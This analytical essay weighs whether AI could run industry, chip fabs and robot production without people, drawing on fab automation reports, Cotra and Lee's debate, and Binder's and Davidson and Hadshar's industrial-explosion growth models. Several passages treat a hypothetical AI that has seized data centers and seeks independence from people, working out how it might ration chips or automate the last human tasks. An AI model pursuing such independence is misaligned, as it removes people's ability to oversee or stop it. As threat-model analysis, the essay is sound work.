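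The Moon is in some ways a harder place to start than Earth, where an AI would have air, water, scrap metal and an enormous number of existing factories. But the designs fairly consistently expect machines to make structures and simple metal parts early on, and to leave electronics, which are harder, until later or import them. This is a problem for AI because it can't run without chips.

### Does assembling robots show that machines could replicate?

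The usual argument from existing factories to replication is missing two steps, even if we accept the most generous figures for FANUC. The argument is roughly that robots already assemble robots with nobody present, so somewhat better robots could continue the process indefinitely.

Final assembly is a small part of making a robot. Before it starts, people have mined and refined the metals, drawn the copper wire, wound the motors, ground the bearings and made the chips. Figure has hundreds of suppliers, which have suppliers of their own, so assembly is probably not most of the work. Fully automating it would leave all the earlier steps to people, just as automating pile driving leaves them most of the work on a solar farm.

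All those suppliers would also have to keep running. Suppose a robot needs parts from 300 factories, and each has a 99% chance of running for a year without people. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 300 run all year is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Spare stocks and duplicate factories would improve the odds a lot. So would robots that could travel to a broken factory and repair it, which today's lights-out factories don't have.

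The best defense of replication is that the old limits came from machines that couldn't perceive or plan. Tom Hedberg, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Assembly that limited technology caused many of the early failures. In the 1980s, computers were weak, many robots were unreliable, and engineers had no good way to simulate a factory before building it. An AI that could see a misaligned keyboard and adjust its grip wouldn't need IBM's fixed tooling. If it could also redesign its own production line, it might have handled the smaller components that Apple's plant couldn't.

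The history of FANUC's sheet metal factory gives this reply some support. The factory makes cabinets for robot controllers, and FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes how the company has rebuilt it since 2000. The first building automated cutting, bending, welding and painting, but small stoppages were a problem. In the second, which opened in 2011, robots with built-in vision made production much more reliable. The third added automatic checks on bends and welds.

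But many of the improvements had little to do with perception. FANUC rearranged the equipment, added buffers so that one machine's delay didn't stop the next, replaced cables with wireless devices, and automated die cleaning. It has worked for more than two decades on automating production of what is basically a metal box, and its stated goal is still to run for long hours "with minimal staff". An AI that could plan might have thought of these changes much sooner, but it would still have had to install and test them.

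The reply therefore seems right that the failures of the 1980s are poor evidence of what robots with far better AI could do. It also weakens the argument from suppliers, because an AI able to run one unfamiliar factory could probably learn to run many others. This is essentially Cotra's case for general-purpose robotics. But her forecast depends on abilities that FANUC's and UBTech's robots don't have, so the success of those factories does little to support it. Better perception also wouldn't remove the need for materials and equipment. A robot that understood bearings perfectly would still need steel and a grinding machine to make one, and it would need a fab to replace its own processor.

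## What would it take to make chips without people?

A closed chip supply chain would produce chips, chip-making tools and the materials for both with no human labor at any step. No company or country has one. Several chipmakers want to run fabs without people by 2030, but those fabs would still need toolmakers, refiners and builders elsewhere.

### From quartz to a server

An AI chip starts as quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Wafer makers melt the silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice them into wafers. People run the mines, refineries and wafer plants, and repair the machinery.

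In the fab, each wafer goes through hundreds of processes. Lithography machines project a pattern onto it, other machines etch the pattern into the surface or add new material, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The patterns are far too small to make by hand. People install, supply and maintain the machines.

Making chips without people would mean automating jobs like those at TSMC's site in Arizona. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, facilities technicians there maintain the pipes, electrical systems and chemical delivery lines. Equipment technicians service the chip-making machines and diagnose faults, and process technicians operate and monitor the chemical and gas systems.

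AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips made in other fabs. Packaging plants mount the processor and memory together and connect them to external circuits. Packaging may be the first step to operate without workers. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* reports that Samsung cut production staff by about 85% on the packaging lines it has converted to run without people, and that breakdowns fell by nearly 90%. Those lines are only a fraction of Samsung's packaging, and the company has no comparable results for a wafer fab.

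Finally, factories mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. If these factories resemble Xiaomi's phone factory, machines place most of the components, and people load the machines and handle anything that isn't routine.

### Why machines move wafers but people repair tools

Modern fabs already move most of their wafers automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that people still move some materials between floors and unpack products, and that workers in older fabs push wafer containers on carts. Robots could probably take over these jobs fairly soon, because the routes are fixed and the containers are similar. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, and have begun work on a standard that would let robots from different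 makers share charging stations.

Repair varies much more. A typical fab has hundreds of tools that need regular, complex maintenance. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* notes that the parts and procedures differ from one tool to the next. Samsung therefore has to standardize the work before robots can do it. Mistakes are also expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* notes that how precisely someone reassembles a tool directly affects yield, the share of chips that work.

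Lam Research, an American toolmaker, has automated a small part of this. In December 2024 it introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm that cleans etching chambers and replaces parts that wear out. Lam claims that the robot installs them more than twice as accurately as people do. But *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) says a human operator controls the robot, so it takes over some of the technician's manual work but still needs a person to run it.

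Notebookcheck reports that Dextro services 50 to 100 chambers, each of which needs monthly maintenance. A hundred chambers would need 1,200 maintenance jobs a year, so a robot that finished 99% of them by itself would still need help about once a month. These jobs are also predictable, whereas when a tool stops for no obvious reason, somebody first has to find the cause.

Inspection is easier to automate. Between April and November 2026, two Spot robots carried out more than 90,000 inspections in the service areas of GlobalFoundries' fabs in Singapore, with a 99% mission success rate, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). Staff use the data to repair equipment before it fails. GlobalFoundries also plans to test Atlas, a humanoid, from early 2027. One goal Boston Dynamics (2026) lists is to find out what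 humanoids could usefully do in a fab, so it is too early to count this test as progress on automating repair.

A labor dispute at Samsung gives a rough idea of how much fabs depend on the people on shift. Many workers skipped the night shift on April 23, 2026, after a protest over pay. According to union figures in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026), output fell 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, and 18% in memory. TrendForce cites a report that the drop in wafer transfers reached 74% on one foundry line.

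Clubic attributes the difference to automation, since memory plants rely less on labor. That is plausible, but the foundry may also have lost a larger share of its workers that night. Eight hours is also too short to see most of the effect of missed repairs. Samsung thought an 18-day strike could shut production down completely, according to Fortune (2026). All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* adds that the lines might then have needed two or three more weeks to return to normal. A last-minute pay agreement averted the strike, so neither estimate was tested.

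### What if every chip worker vanished?

Much of what fab workers know is tacit, meaning they have never written it down. In his debate with Cotra, Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

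If everyone died, AI might be in the same position as the survivors in this example. Cotra thinks it wouldn't be, because companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, or AI will be able to relearn it by experiment. Lee accepted that some AI might by then have the information the others needed, but he wasn't sure how complete it would be.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is a partial test of how much chipmaking depends on experienced workers, because the company had to staff it in a place with little experience of making advanced chips. Construction began in April 2021. In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that too few workers had the expertise to install the equipment, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. TSMC moved its target for starting production from late 2024 to 2025. Quartz cites a report that TSMC was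 sending more than 500 experienced people to help set up the equipment.

The fab then did better than Liu had warned. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that mass production began in the last quarter of 2024 and that the site earned $514 million in profit in 2025. Its early yields were about 4 percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2024), which cites a person who heard the head of TSMC's American division say so on a webinar.

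Lee could cite the shortage of installers as evidence, and Cotra could cite the yields. But World Journal reports that the Arizona fab relied mainly on engineers from Taiwan when production started. The fab therefore shows that experts can get a fab working on another continent in about three and a half years, but it is little guide to Lee's question of how long newcomers would take alone. In his example, the people who make the tools were also gone, whereas TSMC could still call them.

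The training that followed is more useful for judging Cotra's first reason. TSMC's apprenticeships for technicians last 12 to 24 months, and an 11-week course prepares people with no experience for simpler manufacturing jobs. If an AI could learn from experts as efficiently as an apprentice does, it might master a technician's job in about two years, and engineers could then copy it to every fab instead of training each new technician separately. An AI that learns that well could probably absorb a lot of tacit knowledge, provided that companies put it to work beside the experts while they are still there. But the engineers who set up a new process probably know things that take much longer than two years to learn.

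Evidence on whether AI could rediscover the knowledge by itself is harder to find. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes two obstacles to automating chip research that seem to apply here too. Specialists pass on their skills through apprenticeship, which leaves little data to train an AI on, and testing an idea requires a physical experiment.

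If an AI needs two months to learn whether a process change has improved the chips, it can run only 60 rounds of experiments in ten years, however fast it thinks. But it could test thousands of changes in each round and measure wafers partway through instead of waiting for finished chips. Lee's estimate of decades may be about right for people with textbooks but much too long for an AI that designs better experiments. Even an AI that is very good at experiments might take many years if it also had to rebuild broken tools whose makers were gone.

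### Targets for fabs without people

Lee doubted that a fab would run dramatically faster without its workers. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, since TSMC wasn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expected.

Chipmakers seem to expect both benefits. Doh Seung-yong of SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, said the company plans to have an autonomous fab by 2030 because new fabs take a long time to build, so it also has to get more out of existing ones (Korea Times, 2026). Clubic reports that overall efficiency more than doubled on Samsung's converted packaging lines.

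| Company | Target | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Fabs without people by 2030 | Some packaging lines converted; no wafer fab |
| Samsung | Robots in its chip plants by 2028, including for maintenance | Permanent team since September 1; early development |
| SK hynix | An autonomous fab by 2030 | Plan announced in March |
| GlobalFoundries | Tests of the Atlas humanoid from early 2027 | Not started |
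| Samsung, SK hynix and Micron | A shared charging standard for fab robots | Early discussions; no date |

Clubic adds that TSMC and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs around 2030. Samsung has had this target since at least January 2024, when SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* reported it. At the time, the sensing system Samsung was developing for the purpose could automatically handle only the uniformity of the plasma, the charged gas that fabs use to process wafers. The 2028 date for robots comes from TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028*, which notes that robots already handle and inspect wafers.

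Samsung's recent steps are more concrete than the target. In June 2026 it opened a platform that shares live data from its machines with more than 60 equipment suppliers. It had previously kept even error codes inside the plant for security reasons, so a technician had to come in when a machine failed. Suppliers can now diagnose faults remotely. The same records could be used to train an AI on how experts diagnose problems, which should support Cotra's case, but someone still has to come in and replace the part.

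Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) points out that the information on Samsung's plans doesn't include how often people have to step in when robots do the work. That rate would be a far better measure of how close a fab is to running without people than the 2030 date.

"Autonomous" can also mean less than "unmanned". The Elec reports that an SK hynix manager once put the company's fab at level 3 to 4 on a five-level scale. At that level, many processes run without constant monitoring by operators, but plenty of people still work in the building. A company could reach level 5 in production and still employ repair crews. In its own announcement, Samsung promises "AI-driven factories" by 2030, which is a looser goal than the one reported in the press.

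None of the targets in the table covers the companies that supply a fab's wafers, chemicals, spare parts and tools, so even a fab with nobody inside would fall well short of a chip supply that runs without people.

### Getting by without new leading chips

An AI might not need a closed chip supply immediately if it could make its existing stock last. The simplest way is to keep some chips as spares. At the 9% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a data center that ran half its chips would lose 4.5% of its original total each year, so the spares could keep it running at that level for about 11 years. If it ran all its chips from the start, it would be down to half after 7.7 years. If it ran only a tenth, the spares would in theory last a century.

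This assumes that chips in storage don't deteriorate and that the rest of the server lasts as long. But an AI that had taken over most of the world's data centers would start with a very large reserve of chips, and might care more about lasting than running at full capacity.

Another option is to make older kinds of chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which may be especially hard to produce in large numbers. Older chips can be made without these machines, but they do less work for the same electricity. If they did a tenth as much, replacing a 100-megawatt data center would take 1,000 megawatts, with ten times as many solar panels or turbines. That might be worthwhile for an AI whose robots could build solar farms but couldn't repair an EUV machine.

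Existing fabs for older chips may not be the easiest to run without people, however. Tom's Hardware notes that older fabs have less automated transport and rely more on carts. An AI might do better with a new, highly automated fab that made older chips, but somebody would have to build it while people were still around to help.

Better software would also let an AI do more with the same chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve effective computing power, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion) before reaching physical limits. This estimate is necessarily very rough. Software would have to improve by only about 9.4% a year to make up for a 9% annual failure rate, and at that pace it would take over 300 years to reach those limits.

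The chips would run out first. Even if the failure rate never rose with age, a million chips would be down to one after about 150 years, and real chips would wear out much sooner. These substitutes could therefore keep an AI population going for years or perhaps decades, long enough to finish automating the chip industry if most of the work was already done. But they wouldn't make the AI population self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

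### Could chips hold back a fast-growing industry?

Growth is more demanding, because an expanding AI population needs ever more chips. In one economic model of full automation, industry could double in about a year. A critic of the model argued that advanced chips might prevent this, since chip making is very complex and has long lead times, and even enormous spending might not be enough to scale it up. The limit might appear only after several doublings.

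The modeler replied that chip production is a small part of all physical capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost, and that an economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. The modeler conceded that a chip bottleneck might not be visible in data that groups chips into a larger sector. Another participant thought that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly but that production of less advanced chips could grow much faster.

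TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that new fabs take years to bring into production, but that lead times can fall. Its first fab there took about three and a half years from the start of construction to mass production. Work on the third began in early 2026, and TSMC plans to start moving in equipment in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). If production follows a year later, roughly the gap planned for the second fab, the third will have taken about two and a half years. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) attributes TSMC's faster construction abroad to growing experience with local suppliers, regulation and project management. SK hynix broke ground on a plant in Indiana in August 2026 and plans to make HBM there by 2029, according to Money Today's *Memory shortage until the end of 2030* (2026).

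If chip output has to double every year and a fab takes L years to build, companies must start enough fabs today for 2^L times current output. That is 11 times current output if a fab takes three and a half years, and just under 6 times if it takes two and a half. Suppose chip making would be 2% of industry's capital if fabs took no time to build. If companies had to pay for each fab on the day they started it, a build time of two and a half years would raise that share to about 10%. That is expensive but affordable, so the modeler's reply seems right about money.

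Rapid industrial growth is harder to sustain if one input can't grow fast enough at any price. If production of lithography machines grew by 25% a year while the rest of industry doubled every year, then after four years the rest of industry would be 16 times as large, but production of the machines would be only about 2.4 times as large. An AI would have to find a substitute, perhaps older chips or more efficient software, or automate the toolmakers as well. Whether it could automate them in time depends largely on how fast it could acquire their tacit knowledge.

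Davidson and colleagues compare the delays in different kinds of AI progress. Training a new leading model takes about three months. A better chip design can go into production within weeks, but making as many new chips as already exist takes about 12 months, which they estimate from how fast Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled. Building a new fab takes years. They expect companies to automate chip production last, because it involves many physical tasks and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. However, AI might shorten the delays.

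The 12-month figure assumes that production keeps growing. If output has been doubling every year and then stays level, the total made so far equals about 1.44 years of current output (1/ln 2), so making that many again would take about 17 months. A sudden improvement in AI could therefore change chip designs quickly, but for the first two years or so most of the additional chips would have to come from fabs that already existed or that people had already begun to build.

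## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

If machines did all the work in mines, factories and power plants, a shortage of workers could no longer slow industry down. Industry could grow only as fast as existing equipment could make more equipment. Two analyses conclude that such an industry could double about once a year, whereas today's economy takes decades to do so.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar derived this figure from rough data on factories and robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US government's records of what each industry buys from the others. Both analyses assume AI that can do the work people do, and neither predicts when it will exist.

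### Three stages

In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, as in Cotra's example of workers with head cameras and earpieces. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from the extra manual workers available once AI has taken over desk jobs. The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

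The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Its factors overlap, since a firm with better workers is already more productive. The factor of three is in the upper half of the 1.7 to 3.7 range drawn from studies of firms, and using 1.7 would give a total of 6.8. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools, materials and electricity, which the estimate leaves out.

In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A network of factories makes the parts, the robots and the equipment for more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling times in two ways.

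Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate the doubling time from how long a factory takes to produce as much value as its own buildings and equipment are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for each dollar of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. That might be too short, because new factories take time to build and part of the value now pays for human labor. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on about a year or less. The manufacturing data alone support two years, and most of the reduction from there comes from a guess about management.

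The other method compares what a humanoid robot costs with what it could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the best workers might produce six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, and doubling the number of robots would eventually require new factories. Accounting for the new factories raises the estimate to one to two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

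Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and its conclusions aren't entirely consistent. They favor about a year in the main text, but they end the appendix by saying the first doublings will probably take a few years.

They expect growth to speed up later, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. They estimate that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the population, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on, giving an infinite number of robots after six years. Open Philanthropy lists this kind of impossible result among the standard objections to models of explosive growth. The pattern must break at some point, but the first few doublings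 could still happen.

The third stage involves much smaller machines, which could copy themselves faster. As evidence, Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals don't have to build power grids or chip fabs to reproduce, so these rates are a better guide to what physics allows than to how fast an industry could grow.

### A two-sector example

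Binder relies on input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables record how much steel, electricity and other inputs each industry uses, and companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings.

An economy with only two industries shows how the method works. Suppose robots have already replaced all the workers, and:

- a machine in the steelworks makes 20 tons of steel a year
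- a machine in the workshop makes one new machine a year, using 10 tons of steel
- 10% of all machines wear out each year

If the economy has 150 machines, its growth depends on how it divides them:

| Machines in steelworks | Machines in workshop | Steel per year | New machines | Worn out | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 1,500 tons | 75 | 15 | 40% |
| 50 | 100 | 1,000 tons | 100 | 15 | 57% |
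| 30 | 120 | 600 tons | 60 | 15 | 30% |

In the first row, the workshop is too small to use more than half the steel, while the third row has only enough steel to keep half the workshop running. The second row is the best possible division, and an economy that keeps those proportions as it expands can grow by 57% a year for as long as raw materials last.

This maximum is the von Neumann growth rate, g, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. New machines immediately help to make others, so their number grows as e^(gt) and doubles every ln 2 / g years. Here g is 0.57 per year, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.57, or about 1.2 years.

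With about 400 industries, the calculation is the same in principle. Let x be a list of every industry's output. Then g is the largest number for which some x with no negative entries satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is new equipment. To replace human labor, Binder adds two industries to the official list, one that makes robots and one that sells computing power.

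### Binder's results

Binder gives the details in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One of his main cases has factories running at emergency capacity, which is well above normal use. This gives g = 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of about 10.5 months. His other cases are slower or faster:

| Assumptions | g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, equipment used as much as today | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
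| 2017 methods, emergency capacity | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | About 0.42 | 20 months |
| Fully electric, at today's costs | – | Closer to two years than one |
| Methods changed to suit machines | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because, as Binder explains, about four-fifths of output goes to consumption and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting most of the output would be worthwhile.

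The last row of the table doesn't rely on new inventions. Machines wouldn't need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs. They could also use equipment that is cheaper but wears out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Binder's model also allows old production methods, going back to 1947. Older steel mills used more workers but less equipment per ton of steel, which would be a good trade if labor were nearly free, although they would also require more robots per ton.

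Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. If g₀ is the annual growth rate without delays, and new equipment takes L years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies g = g₀e^(−gL). With a six-month delay, a g₀ of 1 falls to 0.70, and the doubling time rises from 8.3 months to 11.8. A g₀ of 4 falls to 1.7, and the doubling time rises from 2.1 months to 4.9. So making factories more productive raises growth less and less unless construction also gets faster.

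### Starting from today's economy

An economy couldn't grow this fast as soon as AI could do all the work. It would first have to correct its mix of capital, like the two-sector economy with too many steelworks. The United States, for example, has many homes, shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to make the transition while keeping consumption at today's level. In this scenario, machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Utilities, which supply electricity, grow the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per unit of output.

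| Output of utilities | Equipment used as much as today | Emergency capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures include no construction delays. With a six-month delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling at emergency capacity takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials and equipment would save a few months at most, because people still use most of the buildings and houses contain little that a factory needs.

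A slow start would matter little. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of income, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. With g at 0.7, investing a tenth as much delays the doubling by only 3.3 years (ln 10 / 0.7).

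The model probably makes the transition look smoother than it would be, because it assumes a planner who knows exactly which equipment every industry will need, whereas real investors would make mistakes. On the other hand, companies might automate a lot of industry before AI could do everything, which would give the transition a head start.

Energy would also be the tightest constraint later on. Binder compares sectors by payback time, which is how long a sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into making it. In an economy powered by today's solar panels, electricity generation has a payback time of about 1.6 years, compared with roughly a month for machine tools. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time of any essential sector, so solar power limits g to about 0.64.

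Solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25 would need far less material. Binder calculates that a solar grid built this way could generate as much energy in about ten days as was used to make it, although it would need types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Energy would then no longer be the obvious limit on growth. He thinks chips, robots and vehicles might limit it more, because they need longer supply chains, and he finds their limits harder to calculate.

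### What the one-year figure takes for granted

The most important assumption is that AI can do all the necessary work. Binder thinks today's AI is far from this, and he doesn't say whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But he argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He adds that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so fairly simple hardware can do skilled work when someone competent controls it. This is good evidence against the view that robot bodies are too clumsy, but weaker evidence against Lee's worry about durability, since a nuclear laboratory can afford technicians to maintain its manipulators.

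But fragile robots might not slow growth much. Binder values a robot's labor at $30 an hour, or about $263,000 for a year of continuous work, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke down every week, lost a day each time and needed a $500 repair, it would still do about $225,000 of work a year and cost $26,000 to repair. Fragility would be a much bigger problem if only people could make the repairs.

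The model's computing costs are less certain. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a central estimate from Carlsmith (2020), which gives a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. A server with eight GPUs, which would cost $425,000 including its share of the data center, could then replace about 130 workers. If matching a brain took 100 times as many operations per second, the server would replace only 1.3 workers, at about $330,000 each.

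Binder tests a tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing, and he writes in his article that growth would not change significantly. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this increase raises the doubling time at today's level of equipment use from 1.2 years to just over two. A hundredfold error in computing costs would matter more, though perhaps not for long, because the cost of running AI of a given ability has been falling quickly.

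He also holds technology fixed, which probably makes his estimates too low, though resource shortages would have the opposite effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but he finds enough minerals for much larger economies. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth slightly.

### Economists' and commenters' objections

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses "explosive" to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's. If today's rate is 3% a year, that means 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Most of Binder's cases are faster than that.

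Many economists expect AI to have a far smaller effect. Binder cites one widely read analysis that estimated AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. He objects that it essentially assumes AI won't improve beyond its 2023 capabilities. His disagreement with such forecasts is therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do, which can't be determined from the input-output tables.

Another reason for doubt, which a participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out, is that earlier transformative technologies didn't bring explosive growth. Binder answers that none of them let factories manufacture workers. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, but their makers could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an industry that made up most of the economy couldn't do.

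The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a more technical objection. In the simplest growth models, output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital. The growth rate stays constant only if α is exactly 1. If α is smaller, returns diminish and growth eventually slows. Binder's equations do assume that doubling every input doubles output. But if α were 0.95, the growth rate would fall by only about 29% over ten doublings, which would make the economy about a thousand times as large. If α were 0.8, it would fall by 75%. The objection is decisive against growth that never slows, but how much it matters for the first decade depends on how far α is below 1.

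One commenter on Binder's posts questioned whether there would be enough demand, asking who would buy a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. After that, growth might depend on governments or companies that wanted more industry for other reasons, such as winning an arms race. Growth also wouldn't require customers if AI systems were trying to expand their own industry.

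Another commenter pointed out that four hours of battery storage isn't enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. The data center described earlier, which has its own solar panels, needed 16 hours. Binder's figures for solar growth are therefore too optimistic wherever they assume four hours of storage.

He concedes that regulation and slow adoption would cause delays, but doubts they could prevent an explosion permanently. If one country banned the robots, another could use them and soon have a much larger industrial base. Grilo (2026) replies in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing an interview with Binder, that his analyses show an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right about the calculations. Competition is a reason to expect countries to allow automation once it works, but it doesn't help predict when AI will be good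 enough.

### If people still do one task in 20

Some economists treat every task as essential, so a few jobs that only people could do would limit total production even if the automated tasks had unlimited output. Binder replies that this limit could be high. If people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one.

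Suppose 100 workers run an industry, and each spends 5% of the day on tasks that machines can't do. Once machines take over the rest, five people working full time could do those tasks at the current level of output, so all 100 could support 20 times as much output, or 4.3 doublings. If those tasks took only 1% of the day, output could double 6.6 times before labor ran short. The real limits would be lower because not every worker could learn the remaining jobs or move to where they were needed.

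The argument is a good answer to the claim that a few unautomated tasks would prevent rapid growth, but the growth it describes wouldn't make AI self-sufficient. If the remaining tasks are essential, the industry wouldn't be even adequate in Cotra's sense, before or after growing 20-fold. In the example, the number of people it depends on would rise from five to 100.

Suppose each new machine in the two-sector economy needs a person to fit one bearing. The economy grows by 57% a year with enough people, but without them it makes no new machines and its existing stock shrinks by 10% a year. An industry that could keep growing by 1% a year with nobody involved would be closer to self-sufficiency than one that doubled every year with human help. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage is the extreme case of growth that depends on people, since output rises about tenfold while people still do nearly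 all the physical work.

Binder thinks people will probably have automated the last tasks by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold. He may be right, since such an economy would have far more AI researchers and robots to work on them. But companies would have little reason to hurry at first, because workers displaced by automation could easily fill the remaining jobs. Labor would become scarce only around the fourth doubling. An AI that wanted to be independent of people would have a reason to automate the last tasks sooner, even at a loss.

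## How soon could there be enough capable robots?

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do the work. For physical jobs, that depends on when robots will be good enough and how fast factories could then make them. Maintaining the world's power lines, for example, would take far more than a thousand robots, and they would need to be able to do tasks such as tightening bolts.

Robots can do most manual work by about 2030 in the short robotics timeline, but not before the mid-2040s in the long one. Many forecasts fall in between.

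### Forecasts of what robots will be able to do

The earliest dates come from people who build or invest in humanoid robots. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, describes their expectations in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Many thought humanoids could take over people's manual jobs in as little as two years, while the more cautious expected a significant economic effect within five years.

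Robot companies have a poor record of meeting their targets. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, aims to make 10,000 robots a year at its RoboFab factory, but *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts its output at about 150 to 500. Figure promised that in 2025 its humanoids would help build other humanoids, but its April 2026 report on its factory didn't mention any doing so.

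Forecasters have been skeptical of Tesla too. The Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027?* sets a low bar of 1,000 identical humanoids that work without a human controlling them. In October 2025, forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of reaching it.

In April 2026 Epoch AI and Metaculus launched a series of questions about robots. As of October, according to Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, forecasters expected commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture by themselves in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to build a small house in August 2032. In June, the forecast for the computer had been August 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Only 16 to 32 people had answered each of these questions, so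 a few new forecasters could move a date by months.

| Milestone | Source | Stated | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids step into manual jobs | Enthusiasts, in Brooks | 2025 | As early as 2027 |
| Robots assemble IKEA furniture | Metaculus | October 2026 | November 2029 |
| Robots assemble a computer | Metaculus | October 2026 | February 2030 |
| Robots build a small house | Metaculus | October 2026 | August 2032 |
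| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | October 2025 | August 2032 (range 2029–2038) |
| First profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | Brooks | September 2025 | After 2035 |
| Humanoids do people's manual jobs as well and more cheaply | Brooks | September 2025 | Not "within decades" |

None of the Metaculus questions is about robots doing most manual work, which includes repairing pumps and climbing poles as well as building houses. The forecasts therefore fit a date somewhat later than the short timeline, but are hard to reconcile with the long one. A robot that could build a house by itself in 2032 would probably not need another 13 years to learn most other manual jobs.

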